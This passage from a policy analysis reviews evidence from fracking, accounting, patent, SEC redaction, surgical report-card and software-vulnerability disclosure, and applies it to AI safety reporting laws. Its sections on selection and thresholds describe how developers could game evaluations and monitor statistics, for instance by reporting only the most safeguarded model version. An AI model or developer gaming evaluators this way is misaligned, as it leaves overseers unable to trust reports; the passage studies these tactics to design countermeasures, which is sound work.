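### Fewer experiments by the best drillers

Mahieux's model predicted that a mandate could reduce experimentation. Fetter and colleagues tested for this by comparing each well's recipe with those of the 1,000 most recent wells. They used an algorithm to group similar recipes into clusters of at least ten, and counted a well as an experiment if its recipe fitted no cluster. The fixed number of wells matters because new recipes would otherwise look less novel as the number of old ones grew.

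Before April 2012, 6.6% of wells were experiments. Afterwards 3.8% were. The companies differed a good deal:

| Companies, by productivity | Experiments before, as % of wells (number) | Experiments after, as % of wells (number) | Other companies' wells that followed, before and after (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest quarter | 7.4 (9) | 1.0 (2) | 0 and 0 |
| Second quarter | 4.9 (12) | 1.5 (12) | 0.03 and 0.21 |
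| Third quarter | 2.0 (6) | 3.0 (41) | 0.18 and 0.56 |
| Highest quarter | 10.3 (11) | 3.5 (27) | 0.06 and 0.64 |

The most productive companies experimented about two-thirds less often, while the rate at which others followed those experiments rose about tenfold. Fetter and colleagues conclude that publication spread the best firms' discoveries and weakened those firms' incentive to make new ones.

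The evidence for the second half of that conclusion is weaker than the percentages suggest. The "before" period covers only seven months, and the top companies' 10.3% rests on 11 wells, so one or two companies that experimented heavily could account for much of it. NBER's *Fracking Disclosures by Firms Spur Productivity, Slow Innovation* (2019), a summary of the paper's first version, gives a fall from 15% to 5.7%, so revision changed the levels but hardly changed the proportional drop. The paper also has no comparison state where recipes stayed hidden, so a maturing technology could explain part of the decline. Companies in the third quartile experimented slightly more after April 2012, even though rivals now followed them almost as often as they followed the leaders.

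The definition of an experiment may add to the problem. A new recipe counts as experimental until about ten similar wells exist. If rivals copy it quickly, some of those wells count as the rivals' experiments instead of the inventor's. Copying could therefore shift recorded experiments from the leaders to other firms even if the leaders invented as much as before. It would not explain why the total number of experiments fell.

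Pennsylvania let drillers withhold individual chemicals from their reports as confidential business information, but rivals still learned from the reports. A company may not know which part of its recipe is valuable, or the disclosed parts may be enough for rivals to learn from. Redacting a few items from an AI developer's account of its training might likewise fail to stop competitors from learning from it.

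These findings don't show whether publication was worthwhile. It was meant to protect people near the wells, and *Internalizing Externalities* (Leuz, Bonetti and Michelon, 2023) examines what such laws did for water quality. Fetter and colleagues note that disclosure to a competent regulator alone could have achieved many of the benefits equally well. That may not have held in Pennsylvania, where the early reports were hard to reach mainly because the regulator had too few staff and a clumsy procedure. An agency that couldn't upload a form for 18 months probably wasn't studying it closely.

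### Accounts that contain no recipe

Ordinary company accounts reveal much less about how a firm makes its products, but they show where it earns money. European Union rules require limited-liability companies to publish financial statements and a management report that discusses risks, strategy, and research and development. Each country may exempt private firms below a certain size from most of these requirements, and the threshold varies by country. *Reporting Regulation and Corporate Innovation* (Breuer, Leuz and Vanhaverbeke, 2019) uses these differences to study innovation in up to 26 countries between 2000 and 2018.

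They worked out a standard mix of firm sizes for each industry across Europe and applied each country's size limits for mandatory reporting to it. This gives the share of firms that would have to report if the industry had the same mix of sizes in every country, so the measure varies only with the rules and with lasting differences between industries. Comparing industries by the actual share of firms that report would be misleading, because a successful industry has bigger firms, and bigger firms have to report. The innovation data come from a confidential survey conducted through national statistical offices or research centres, so firms have little reason to hide innovations from it.

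When another 10% of an industry's firms had to report, the share of firms that innovated was 5% lower, relative to the average. If 40% of firms had been innovating, for example, the share would be 38%. The average firm also spent less on innovation. Total industry spending did not fall, so a few firms must have spent more, and Breuer and colleagues find that these were mostly larger firms. Firms that had to report innovated less, while their competitors, suppliers and customers innovated more, as one would expect if those other firms were learning from the reports.

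Several other results fit this explanation. Reporting firms earned lower profit margins and had lower sales of products that were new to the market. They came up with fewer innovations of their own, but imitation did not decline. Reporting did make it easier to raise money, as its supporters hope, but not enough to make up for the loss. Some firms, especially large ones, also turned to patents to protect their inventions.

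Germany provides a separate test. It had the same reporting law as its neighbours but did not enforce it until 2007, when pressure from the European Union led to a reform. The reform applied only to limited-liability firms, so it affected some local markets more than others. Breuer and colleagues followed more than 20,000 firms from 2002 to 2013. Where more firms had to start reporting, fewer firms innovated, and here total local spending on innovation also fell. The decline came largely from niche markets with one or two firms, most of them small. Such a firm may have relied on a profitable niche that nobody else had noticed until its accounts revealed it. A market that small also had no neighbouring firm to benefit from the information.

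This result is worrying because it suggests that even summary figures can do harm. Competitors apparently learned enough from the accounts to make innovation less rewarding, although the accounts contained no formulas or designs. Knowing where the profit is can be as useful to a competitor as knowing how to make the product.

The shift towards larger firms is harder to interpret. It may be a general effect of mandated reporting, since a big company is better able to enter a market it reads about and to survive others entering its own. But the largest European firms must report whatever limits their country sets, so the rules varied only for smaller firms. Innovation may have moved from firms that stricter rules covered to firms whose duties stayed the same. Breuer and colleagues leave both explanations open. They also caution that their measure counts anything new to the firm as innovation,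 however minor, and that less innovation doesn't always mean lower welfare.

AI disclosure laws have the opposite pattern, placing the heaviest duties on the largest developers and exempting small ones. Public reports would still favour the largest developers if the benefit depends on size, because they can best use what they read about each other. If it depends instead on who has to report, the gains would go to developers outside the law, including smaller and foreign companies. The European study can't show which is more likely.

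### Earlier publication with legal protection

The history of American patents is more encouraging. Until 2000, the US patent office published an application only when it granted the patent, which took about three and a half years on average, so failed applications stayed secret. The American Inventors Protection Act of 1999 required publication 18 months after filing, for applications filed from 29 November 2000. Opponents included 26 Nobel laureates, who told the Senate that the change would harm inventors and stifle new inventions.

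Hegde, Herkenhoff and Zhu (2022), in *Patent Publication and Innovation*, tested that prediction using 316,563 American applications filed between 1998 and 2003. Each had a "twin" application for the same invention in Europe, where the patent office already published after 18 months. The invention's quality therefore can't explain a difference in interest between the two applications. If interest in the American patents rose after the law while interest in their twins did not, earlier publication is the likely cause. The working paper estimates the acceleration at about two years, and the published version, Hegde, Herkenhoff and Zhu (2023), estimates it at about a year and a half.

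After the change, later patents cited the American ones 14.7% more often over ten years, and the first citations arrived 25–29% sooner. Inventions in related but distant areas became more alike, which suggests inventors built on each other's work. Inventions that were already very similar became less alike, and applicants abandoned fewer applications, which suggests inventors wasted less effort on duplicates. Patenting rose by about 6%.

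Research spending did not fall either, though opponents of the law had predicted a collapse. The law shortened secrecy most for firms in technologies with the slowest patent decisions. Firms with one standard deviation more exposure, equal to publication about 16 months sooner, increased research spending by 4% after the law. Hegde and colleagues compare this with raising the US research tax credit by 6 to 16 percentage points. This result is less secure than the citation results because it has no twins for comparison, and slow-moving patent classes may have been growing for other reasons.

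Inventors had protection that Pennsylvania's drillers lacked. Once the patent office granted a patent, its owner could claim reasonable royalties from anyone who had used the invention since publication, as long as the published and granted claims were substantially identical. Hegde and colleagues expect that without this right some inventors would have preferred to wait. Applicants who gave up foreign protection could also opt out of early publication, but Hegde and colleagues cite earlier research in which about 8% of applicants did so. Most inventors who had already decided to patent did not find 18-month publication a serious threat. The opt-out rate is little guide to inventors who preferred secrecy to patents, because they never appear in the data.

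Each invention with a twin application was going to become public in Europe after 18 months anyway, but publishing it in the United States still made a difference. The effect was larger for inventions whose twin was published in Japanese in Japan, and smallest for those that an international office published in a single collection. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* is right that publishing what competitors already know does little harm, but a regulator should check that they know it, not just that it is public.

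### From drillers and inventors to AI developers

AI developers resemble the drillers more than the patent applicants. They protect most of their methods by secrecy, and a safety law that requires a report gives them no right to royalties. Lawmakers could add such a right, but it would be hard to enforce. A patent owner can often buy a rival's product and examine it, but a training method leaves few traces outside the rival's data centre. The developer would also have to prove that the rival had read about the method instead of discovering it independently. The patent evidence therefore strongly supports disclosure with compensation, but only weakly supports making AI companies publish their training methods.

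Pennsylvania's reports were useful to rivals because they showed the inputs to each well, which rivals could compare with the output they could already see. AI developers publish capability scores for most of their models, so the output is largely public. Publishing a detailed data mixture, architecture and training schedule would reveal the inputs. A report that a model failed a safety test, or that a safeguard stopped a certain share of attacks, only describes more of the output and gives a competitor much less to copy. On this evidence, the public report should cover results, and developers should give the details of training to the overseer in confidence.

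The European accounts complicate that rule because they also describe results. Some figures about internal deployment might help rivals in the same way a published profit margin does. If a developer reported that its own agents had taken over most of one kind of research task, rivals would learn that this kind of task is worth automating, even without seeing any code. This is an inference from very different companies, but it is a reason to publish such figures as broad ranges or after a delay, even when they look harmless.

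The small number of developers also matters, but it is hard to say in which direction. Between 32 and 35 drillers were active in most years of the Pennsylvania study, completing around 1,100 wells a year, so a driller could try a copied recipe almost at once and see the result within months. A frontier developer begins few very large training runs and can't test every borrowed idea at full scale. Its chips and software may also differ from its rival's, much as the rock differs between regions. But a company with only a few serious competitors can study every page they publish. AI developers can also learn from each other by hiring each other's staff and distilling each other's models. If those channels work like the drillers' contractors, mandated reports may add little to what already leaks.

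Economists usually count it as a gain when good methods spread and a loss when leaders experiment less. With frontier AI, both judgements depend on whether the method improves safety or capabilities. If a report on safeguards lets a weaker developer adopt a better one, nearly everyone benefits. But the spillover is harmful if a report on training helps that developer build a model with dangerous abilities sooner, and in that case it might even be good for the leader to experiment less. Sharing safety methods also has a drawback, since a developer that must share every safety improvement may invest less in finding the next one. A disclosure rule therefore needs to treat safety and capability methods separately, which will be difficult where one technique serves both.

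Making public reports inconvenient to read won't keep them from competitors for long. FracFocus originally made bulk downloading difficult, but by late 2012 two outside groups had copied the database, and one of them soon published it. To protect a fact from rivals, the law has to restrict access to it.

A fixed delay is more promising, but AI changes so quickly that few warnings about a model would still be useful after the 18 months that the patent office waits before publishing an application. The delay could work for the public version of a report describing a training method, if the overseer gets the original immediately and has the staff to read it.

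## Natural experiments on whether reporting changes conduct and how firms weaken it

Imitation among drillers was a side effect of the fracking rules, which states introduced to protect people near the wells. To test whether the rules worked, Leuz and colleagues used river measurements, which didn't depend on what the drillers chose to report.

### Cleaner rivers

A fracked well brings a lot of wastewater to the surface, including brine from deep rock. The brine is rich in bromide, chloride, barium and strontium, which don't decay in rivers. High levels of these salts near a well therefore suggest a spill or leak, whatever chemicals the driller used.

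Sixteen states introduced fracking disclosure rules at different times between August 2010 and March 2015. Leuz and colleagues collected 325,351 water readings taken from 2,209 watersheds between 2006 and 2019. They compared watersheds with fracking to nearby ones without it, before and after each state's rule, to cancel out any trend common to both. Salt levels fell by 14% relative to other watersheds in the state, and by 9% relative to watersheds in the same river sub-basin. The sub-basin comparison is closer, but some of its unfracked watersheds lie downstream of wells and would also have become cleaner, which hides part of the effect. When the comparison includes only higher-lying watersheds, the estimate rises to about 17%. Bromide, which agencies measured least often, showed no reliable change by itself.

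Several checks support the result. Watersheds with only conventional wells, which the rules didn't cover, showed no similar drop. Pollution from a new fracked well peaks 91 to 180 days after drilling starts, when most of the wastewater comes up, and this peak shrank by 22%. In four states with spill records, the chance of an incident in a given watershed and month fell by about six percentage points. Drillers started slightly fewer wells, but more than 90% of the improvement came from cleaner operation.

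The forms covered the well's location, the operator and the chemicals, but not how the driller handled wastewater, which mattered most for the rivers. So drillers improved something they didn't have to report. They also reported a smaller share of hazardous chemicals in their recipes, but salt levels in the rivers fell about as much where recipes had changed little.

Leuz and colleagues attribute the improvement to public pressure. After the rules took effect, local newspapers wrote more about fracking's environmental effects, anti-fracking groups gained volunteers and protests became more common. Salt levels also fell further where there was more pressure, as these conversions of their estimates show:

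| Condition | Fall in salts where it held | Fall elsewhere |
|---|---|---|
| A local newspaper existed before the rule | 17% | 9% |
| A local environmental group existed before the rule | 13% | 9% |
| News coverage rose after the rule | 20% | 6% |
| Volunteer numbers rose after the rule | 30% | 9% |
| Listed companies owned an above-median share of wells | 13% | 6% |
| The state set a short filing deadline | 14% | 2% |

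The newspapers and groups that already existed provide the cleanest evidence, because the rules can't have created them. But those two differences are only weakly significant, and salts fell by about 9% even where there was no local paper or group. Pressure from further away may explain that drop, or something else may have contributed.

The study by Leuz and colleagues is a strong argument for publishing something, because a report that goes only to a regulator can't set off protests or news stories. It doesn't directly test confidential reporting, though, since it gives no separate estimate for Pennsylvania, where drillers at first reported only to the regulator. Some regulators can also fine a company or stop its work, which neighbours can't do.

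AI developers have no neighbours in quite this sense. Journalists, employees, customers and legislators could still put pressure on them, but nobody can measure a developer's carelessness independently of its own reports, as river gauges can for fracking. Publication would probably improve AI developers' conduct somewhat, but the fracking percentages can't be used to estimate how much.

### Old facts in a new place

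A disclosure can change conduct even when the facts are already public. The US Dodd-Frank Act of 2010, mainly a finance law, required listed mining companies to include their injuries and safety citations in their financial reports, and to make a separate filing whenever they received an "imminent danger order" for a particularly serious breach. The federal mine regulator already published all this on its website.

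Chicago Booth's *Is Dodd-Frank an Instrument of Social Change?* describes how Hans Christensen, Eric Floyd, Lisa Yao Liu and Mark Maffett compared mines whose owners had to file under Dodd-Frank with mines whose owners didn't. Safety citations fell by about 11%, injuries by 13% and productivity by 0.9%. Companies might have lowered their injury figures by leaving some injuries unrecorded, but government inspectors issue the citations, and the lost productivity suggests that the mines changed how they operated.

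The extra filing seems to have worked by reaching investors. When a company reported an imminent danger order in a financial filing, mutual funds' ownership of its shares fell more than twice as much as when the order appeared only on the mine regulator's website. The median share-price reaction was also 1.4 percentage points worse when a violation appeared in both places. Investors may not have known about the regulator's data or may have found it hard to use.

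An AI developer could be required to include its failed safety tests and serious incidents in its annual report to shareholders and in the documents business customers read before they buy. This is about the least risky measure available, as long as rivals and attackers already know the facts. However, it works only if readers act on the information, and investors and customers might react strongly to a data leak but hardly at all to a worrying biological-weapons test. An unlisted developer would also face no drop in share price.

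### Redaction

A company under pressure can change its report instead of its conduct, for example by blacking out the awkward parts. A US rule change in 2019 made this easier. Listed companies must file their important contracts with the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the US financial regulator, which publishes them. In 2019, a company could redact a passage if publication would cause competitive harm and the passage was not "material", meaning important to investors. Both conditions are hard to meet at once, since a price or quantity that would interest a rival will often interest an investor too.

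Before 2019, a company that wanted to redact a contract had to send the SEC an unredacted copy and a reason for each deletion. Now it can usually file the contract with the deletions marked and a statement that they qualify for redaction. SEC staff may still ask questions afterwards, but they review only some filings.

Thompson, Urcan and Yoon (2022), in *Do Companies Redact Material Information From Confidential SEC Filings?*, tested whether the hidden passages were unimportant. After companies filed redacted contracts, insiders traded significantly more and share prices took longer than usual to settle, neither of which would be expected if the hidden passages were unimportant. SMU Cox's *Redacted* (2023), a summary from Yoon's university, reports that both purchases and sales by insiders rose, and that the price comparison covered the 253 trading days after each filing. Once the SEC stopped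 requiring approval for redactions, companies redacted 23% more often and the insider trading became more pronounced, but the speed at which prices settled didn't change.

The companies most likely to start redacting had high profits and high research spending, so many of them probably had real secrets to protect. The rule also changed for everyone at once, which leaves no unaffected group for comparison. Alferov's *The Impact of Change in the Legal Definition of Confidentiality* (2026) extended the data to early 2021 and found that the rises in redaction and insider trading became smaller. When the SEC then dropped the competitive-harm condition, redaction did not increase further. However, Wilhelm and Byrne's *Silent Treatment* searched the filings for standard redaction phrases and estimated 4,247 redacted documents in 2022, against an average of 2,635 a year from 2012 to 2018. Companies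 very likely redacted more after 2019, but it is uncertain how much of the increase was abuse.

*The Unintended Consequences of Deregulating Confidential Treatments* (Han, 2026) finds that after deregulation, a company's redactions depended less on how much competition it faced and more on how needlessly complicated its other reports were. This suggests that some companies may have begun redacting to obscure information from investors.

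Requiring companies to get approval before they redact information seems the obvious countermeasure. Wilhelm and Byrne report that the SEC formally refused only one such request between 2014 and 2018. Companies withdrew another 1% after the SEC objected, and the SEC granted 11% only after the company reduced or modified its redactions. Approval therefore changed about one request in eight, and the prospect of review may have deterred others. Preparing a request also took little work or money. The SEC estimated ten hours of work, or $4,000 for a company that used outside lawyers.

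*Do Firms Redact Information from Material Contracts to Conceal Bad News?* studies the system under which companies had to request redactions in advance, and suggests that it did not catch every attempt to hide bad news. Companies requested more redactions when short sellers, who profit if a share price falls, were betting against them more heavily than public information would explain. Among companies that made requests, those with more of these unexplained bets later performed worse. The link was stronger where outside monitoring was weak.

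An AI law could require developers to give the overseer the full text and a reason for each redaction, and let the overseer order publication if the reason is poor. The SEC's experience makes it fairly certain that this would remove some unjustified redactions. It is much less certain that an overseer would recognise a technical passage that hides a bad safety result. Kolev, Lee and Neamtiu found that companies that redacted contracts were also more likely to omit other facts the rules required, such as the names of major customers. An overseer with few staff could therefore start with the developers that redact the most.

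Fracking disclosures provide evidence closer to safety reporting. Drillers withheld the chemical's name as a trade secret in about 16% of more than 450 million entries. *Comply or Explain* (Jiang, 2024) tested whether drillers disclosed more near water-monitoring stations, separating those likely to have valuable recipes from those unlikely to have any. A real secret is equally valuable wherever the well is, so protecting one gives a driller no reason to disclose more near a station. Among listed companies unlikely to have valuable recipes, the share of information withheld was 6.2 percentage points lower near a station, a difference of more than a third of the average rate. Drillers likely to have valuable recipes showed no consistent difference.

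Jiang found this pattern only among listed companies, whose wells Leuz and colleagues also link to the larger improvements in water quality. Public pressure may therefore have made the same kind of company both cleaner and more secretive. The monitors had a greater effect in states with stricter rules for trade-secret claims and where regulators had more money. This suggests combining a review of redactions with independent tests of whatever the redacted passages describe. If an evaluator may attack a safeguard at any time, the developer gains less by redacting its known weaknesses. The combination should carry over to AI better than reviewing redactions alone, but only for dangers that somebody knows how to test.

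### Staying below the threshold

A company can avoid a reporting duty by staying too small for it. Private companies can do this under the European accounting rules, whose size limits Breuer and colleagues used to study innovation. A company moves into a higher reporting class when it exceeds two of three limits, on assets, sales and employees, for two years in a row.

In *Size Management by European Private Firms to Minimize Proprietary Costs of Disclosure* (2018), Darren Bernard, David Burgstahler and Devrimi Kaya found more companies than expected just below the size limits that trigger more disclosure. If companies ignored the limits, there would be about as many just below each one as just above it. Avoiding the cost of an audit may be part of the reason, since crossing a limit often makes one compulsory, but Bernard and colleagues conclude that companies also wanted to keep information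 from competitors.

The two-out-of-three rule makes avoidance easier. A company with few employees, assets well above the limit and sales just above it can stay in the lower class just by delaying some sales until January, because it then exceeds only one limit. If exceeding any single limit triggered the duty, the company would have to shrink its assets too.

An AI developer can control its training compute more precisely than a manufacturer can control its sales. A developer planning a run at the legal threshold of 10^26 operations could stop at 9.9 × 10^25, using 1% less compute with almost no loss in quality. It might also move work into stages that the law doesn't count, such as generating training data with another model. A company that needs several times the threshold to compete can't stay under it as easily, so avoidance is mainly a risk among developers just behind the leaders.

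Lawmakers can discourage developers from staying just below a disclosure threshold in three sensible ways. They can count all the computing that went into a model, including later training and the production of its training data. They can apply the law to developers that exceed the limit on any one of several measures, such as compute, revenue or number of users. And they can require a short confidential notice at a much lower level, say a tenth of the threshold, so that the overseer can see who has stopped just short. Given the European evidence, some companies will very likely respond to a sharp cutoff, and these changes would make the law harder to avoid. Whether an overseer could verify the compute figures is less predictable, and there may be too few developers near any threshold for researchers to measure the effect.

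### Choosing what gets measured

The best-known case of selection comes from heart surgery. In the early 1990s, New York and Pennsylvania published death rates for coronary bypass operations by hospital and by surgeon, adjusted for how ill the patients were. New York's adjusted rate fell by 41% between 1989 and 1992, which seemed to show that disclosure had worked.

A surgeon can lower their reported death rate by turning away very sick patients, without getting better at surgery. Suppose 80 ordinary patients each have a 2% chance of dying in an operation and 20 very sick patients each have a 10% chance. If the surgeon operates on all 100, the expected number of deaths is 3.6, a rate of 3.6%. If the surgeon turns away ten of the very sick patients, it falls to 2.6 deaths in 90 operations, a rate of 2.9%. But if those ten each have a 20% chance of dying without surgery, total expected deaths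 rise to 4.6. Adjusting the rate for how sick patients are is meant to prevent this, but it fails when the surgeon can see a risk that the formula leaves out.

David Dranove, Daniel Kessler, Mark McClellan and Mark Satterthwaite looked for this behaviour in *Is More Information Better?* (2003). They used records from 1987 to 1994 of elderly Americans in Medicare, the public health insurance programme, to compare the two states with others that had no report cards. They followed everyone admitted with a heart attack, whether or not they had surgery, so that surgeons' choices about whom to operate on wouldn't determine which patients were counted.

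Bypass patients in New York and Pennsylvania became healthier before surgery, relative to those elsewhere, which is a sign that healthier patients were being selected. Surgeons also did more operations, mostly on healthier people. Among heart-attack patients as a whole, costs rose and health outcomes got worse, especially for the sickest. One benefit was that very ill patients became more likely to go to teaching hospitals, which may suit them better. Dranove and colleagues concluded that the report cards did harm overall, at least in the short run. In a 1996 survey by Eric Schneider and Arnold Epstein, 63% of the Pennsylvania heart surgeons who answered said they had become less willing to operate on severely ill patients.

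An AI developer can make similar choices without publishing a false figure. It can report test results for the version of a model with the most safeguards while its own staff use a version with fewer. It can count incidents only in the products where it expects few, or withhold a risky feature only in the setting that the evaluator examines.

An overseer can counter this by measuring a group that the developer can't choose. It could require results for every version in use, including internal ones, and draw its own random sample of logs instead of accepting the developer's examples. If the developer reports how many dangerous actions its monitor caught, the overseer also needs the total number of actions the monitor examined and an independent check of some of those it passed. The surgical evidence strongly supports this approach, but AI has no equivalent of Medicare's list of patients. Someone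 would have to keep a complete register of models and their uses, and a developer might leave out the model that matters. The approach should therefore work well for released models and less reliably for internal ones.

### Text that would fit any company

A company can also comply with a disclosure rule by publishing a long report that contains little information. In *The Evolution of 10-K Textual Disclosure* (2017), Travis Dyer, Mark Lang and Lorien Stice-Lawrence found that the median American annual report grew from about 23,000 words in 1996 to nearly 50,000 in 2013. Companies also used more stock phrases, repeated more of their own text and gave fewer specific details, such as names, dates and amounts.

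Dyer and colleagues traced the extra words using an algorithm that sorts text into topics by which words tend to appear together. Three of the 150 topics accounted for virtually all the growth: fair-value accounting, internal controls and risk factors. New rules from regulators and accounting standard-setters explained most of it. The study followed a long-run trend without an unaffected comparison group, so it is weaker evidence of cause than the water study. Still, the growth was concentrated in the topics the new rules covered, and it is hard to think of another reason why companies would suddenly have written so much about internal controls.

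Companies have good reasons to write like this. A general warning about cyberattacks offers some legal protection if an attack happens and reveals nothing to competitors, while a specific account of last month's attack could lead to a lawsuit. AI developers face the same incentives when a law requires them to describe their "approach" to catastrophic risk. They could respond with a sentence such as "we apply appropriate safeguards before deployment", which would be equally true of careful and careless companies.

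Stephen Brown, Xiaoli Tian and Jennifer Wu Tucker (2018) found that companies made their risk-factor sections more specific after the SEC sent letters criticising those of the industry leader, a close rival or many of their peers, even when they had received no letter themselves. A regulator with limited staff could therefore improve a whole industry's reports by publicly criticising a few prominent ones.

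For AI, the law could replace broad descriptions with questions that have definite answers: which tests the developer ran, what result would have delayed the release, who had the authority to delay it, and what changed since the last report. Such questions are very likely to produce more specific answers. It is less certain that the answers would stay informative, because developers would soon learn which wording satisfies the regulator and copy it from each other. The regulator would have to change some of the questions every year and send back answers that could have come from any company.

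## Security evidence on what attackers gain from publication and from regulators' files

Redaction is easiest to justify when the hidden passage would help an attacker. Computer security has the longest record of evidence on how much attackers gain from disclosure, because researchers find thousands of software flaws every year and must decide whom to tell.

### Publication hurries both makers and attackers

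Ashish Arora, Ramayya Krishnan, Rahul Telang and Yubao Yang measured the effect on software companies in *An Empirical Analysis of Software Vendors' Patch Release Behavior* (2010). They combined records from SecurityFocus, a website where people often published flaws immediately, and CERT, a coordination centre at Carnegie Mellon University. CERT warned the company first and published the flaw 45 days later, whether or not the company had a patch ready to fix it.

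Once a flaw was public, companies that had not yet fixed it were nearly two and a half times as likely to release a patch on any given day. If a company had a 1% daily chance of finishing a patch while the flaw was secret, publication would raise that chance to about 2.5% and cut the median wait from 69 days to 27. Companies were also slower to fix flaws that CERT had not handled. Those flaws may have mattered less, but CERT's technical analysis and contacts may also have helped companies patch faster, which would support having a competent overseer.

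Arora, Telang and Xu (2008), in *Optimal Policy for Software Vulnerability Disclosure*, explain why companies need the pressure of a publication deadline. A company pays for the patch but suffers only part of the damage from attacks, so it usually releases the patch later than would be best for society. In their model, a public body decides how long the company has before the vulnerability is published, and it does best to shorten this period so that the company releases the patch sooner. Allowing more time doesn't always produce a better patch.

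In *Information Disclosure and the Diffusion of Information Security Attacks*, Mitra and Ransbotham (2015) used alerts from intrusion detectors to compare attacks on flaws that the finder published immediately (full disclosure) with attacks on flaws that the finder first reported privately (limited disclosure). Attacks spread faster and reached more firms after full disclosure. The effect was larger when people were reporting many flaws at the same time, which suggests that attackers take advantage of overworked defenders.

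The data cover 2.4 billion alerts at 960 firms, according to the researchers' summary on LSE's business blog. The total number of attacks was about the same under both kinds of disclosure, because attacks on fully disclosed flaws also ended sooner. An earlier version, Ransbotham and Mitra's *The Impact of Immediate Disclosure on Attack Diffusion and Volume* (2013), found slightly fewer total attacks under full disclosure. Attackers give up on a flaw when it stops working, so the early end suggests that defenders also acted sooner. However, intrusion detectors mostly recognise attacks that are already known, so they may have missed early attacks on secret flaws. That would make limited disclosure look safer than it was.

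*Prioritization to Prediction, Vol. 7* (2021), a study by Cyentia with the security company Kenna Security, looked at exploit code, meaning a program that attacks through a particular flaw. It used records from nearly 500 organisations and covered flaws published from 2017 to 2020. When exploit code came out before the patch, attacks started 98 days earlier on average. Defenders also took longer to fix these flaws, 63 days on average against 53 for others, and tools for detecting the attacks arrived later.

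Exploit code existed for 6.5% of the flaws. Cyentia's figures imply that attackers used about 20% of the flaws with code and 2.6% of those without. The availability of code can't explain the whole gap, since people prefer to write it for flaws worth attacking. Still, the three sets of results fit together fairly well. Publishing the existence of a flaw pressures the responsible company to fix it, whereas publishing exploit code mainly helps attackers. An AI disclosure law could therefore provide much of the benefit of publicity without making any methods public.

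A patch protects users only once they install it. Cyentia found that organisations fixed half of the flaws in their Google and Microsoft products within about 22 days, but took roughly 900 days to do the same for Linux and SAP. Repair times probably vary even more between AI models. A developer that runs a model on its own servers can repair a safeguard for every user at once, and could publish the details soon afterwards. Nobody can repair every downloaded copy of an open-weight model, so a method for defeating its safeguards stays useful to attackers for as long as people use the model.

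### Coordinated disclosure and the PHP leak

Coordinated disclosure is meant to keep pressure on the maker to fix a flaw without giving attackers a head start. The finder tells the maker privately, and they publish the flaw once a patch is ready. Most finders also set a deadline after which they publish even without a patch. Project Zero, Google's team for finding security flaws, normally allows 90 days. It reported that companies took an average of 52 days to fix flaws in 2021, down from about 80 three years earlier.

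The arrangement can fail when the maker feels too little pressure or too many people know the secret. Both problems occurred with two flaws in PHP, a programming language that about 70% of websites use.

Constantin (2026) reports in *A structural failure* that the PHP Foundation, which supports the language, knew about one of the flaws in 2024, but that work on it stalled for months. Whittaker (2026) reports in *PHP had a rough week for security* that researchers thought at the time that attackers couldn't exploit the bugs. In 2026 a team at the security firm Calif built working attacks with the help of AI and reported them privately. The attacks made it urgent to fix a flaw that hadn't changed since 2024.

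Then, on 20 October 2026, shortly before the patches were released, a user of the forum Hacker News posted the flaws' official identifiers (Poireault, 2026, *Critical PHP Vulnerabilities Leaked Ahead of Scheduled Security Patch*). The post also listed the affected versions and warned that an attacker could take over a server, but it exaggerated the severity score and gave the wrong release date. The user later said they hadn't known about the restrictions (Tom's Hardware, *Devastated forum user who accidentally broke the PHP news embargo comes clean*).

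The PHP Foundation also accused Chainguard, a company that distributes secured software, of breaking the embargo (Gooding, 2026, *PHP Foundation Says Chainguard Broke Security Embargo Ahead of Emergency Patches*). Chainguard had shipped fixes before the agreed time, and its chief executive, Dan Lorenc, said reports of attacks justified this. Barnes (2026), in *Chainguard Broke the php2shell Embargo*, finds those reports unconvincing. An early fix can reveal more than a forum post because attackers can compare the repaired program with the old one.

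The leaks may not have helped attackers much. Arghire (2026), in *PHP2Shell Exploitation Started Days Before Patches*, dates the first attempts to 17 October, three days before the forum post. If that is right, somebody already knew enough to try. Mass activity began only after the project released its patches on 21 October, which suggests that the official release helped attackers more than the forum post did. Whittaker concludes that defenders largely averted a wave of mass hacks, and Irei (2026), in *PHP2Shell postmortem*, asks whether the industry overreacted.

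Official warnings before the patch contained much the same facts as the leak. The EU's computer emergency team and Britain's National Cyber Security Centre named the product, called the problem critical and told organisations to get ready. The EU team suggested disconnecting exposed systems that couldn't install the patch immediately, and some European governments did take servers offline (PHP Architect's *The PHP Podcast 2026.10.22* (2026)). Defenders can therefore make good use of a warning about a flaw's existence and severity even before a fix exists. Such a warning can also help attackers, because anyone can read PHP's source code and a hint about where to look shortens the search. With the patch only a day away, the benefit probably outweighed that risk. The case for a warning would have been much weaker in 2024, when no patch was in sight.

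A flaw reported as fixed may also still be exploitable. In November PHP patched seven more critical flaws, including one that the October patch had only partly fixed (Arghire 2026, *PHP Patches Seven Critical RCE Vulnerabilities*). Someone other than the developer should therefore attack a repaired AI safeguard before anyone publishes how the old version failed.

In *PHP2Shell*, Moussouris (2026) compares this case with a flaw that Dan Kaminsky found in the internet's address system in 2008, and expects many more multiparty disclosures as researchers with AI tools audit the same basic software. Given Mitra and Ransbotham's finding about busy periods, a surge in reports would itself help attackers.

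### Overseers who might use the flaws

A government that collects unrepaired flaws could also exploit them. Since September 2021, China has required makers of network products to report a flaw to its industry ministry within 48 hours of learning about it. The rule also bars people from giving unpublished details to anyone abroad except the product's maker. In December 2021, the ministry suspended a partnership with Alibaba Cloud for six months after one of the company's engineers reported a very serious flaw in the widely used Log4j software to the project's American maintainers and the company did not promptly tell the ministry.

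*Sleight of Hand* (2023), a study by Dakota Cary and Kristin Del Rosso for the Atlantic Council, an American think tank, found that the reports reach a part of the Ministry of State Security, an intelligence service with its own hacking operations. Microsoft said in its *Digital Defense Report 2022* that Chinese state groups were using more previously unknown flaws, and that this probably reflected the rule's first full year.

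That is suggestive, but it rests on timing, and these groups may have been improving anyway. Older evidence is more convincing about the motive, though it predates the 2021 rule. In 2017 Priscilla Moriuchi and Bill Ladd of the security company Recorded Future studied a flaw database run by the same intelligence service. It published flaws after 13 days on average, compared with 33 for the American equivalent, but it was unusually slow to publish some serious flaws that hackers were exploiting. In 2018 they found that the database's operators had changed the publication dates of nearly all the late entries.

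An AI overseer with ties to an intelligence service would face the same temptation. It might want to leave a weakness in a foreign developer's model unfixed, or use a domestic model's dangerous ability itself. A disclosure law can forbid both and require the overseer to report every weakness to whoever can fix it. But outsiders would struggle to tell whether the overseer complied, so keeping it separate from the intelligence service is safer.

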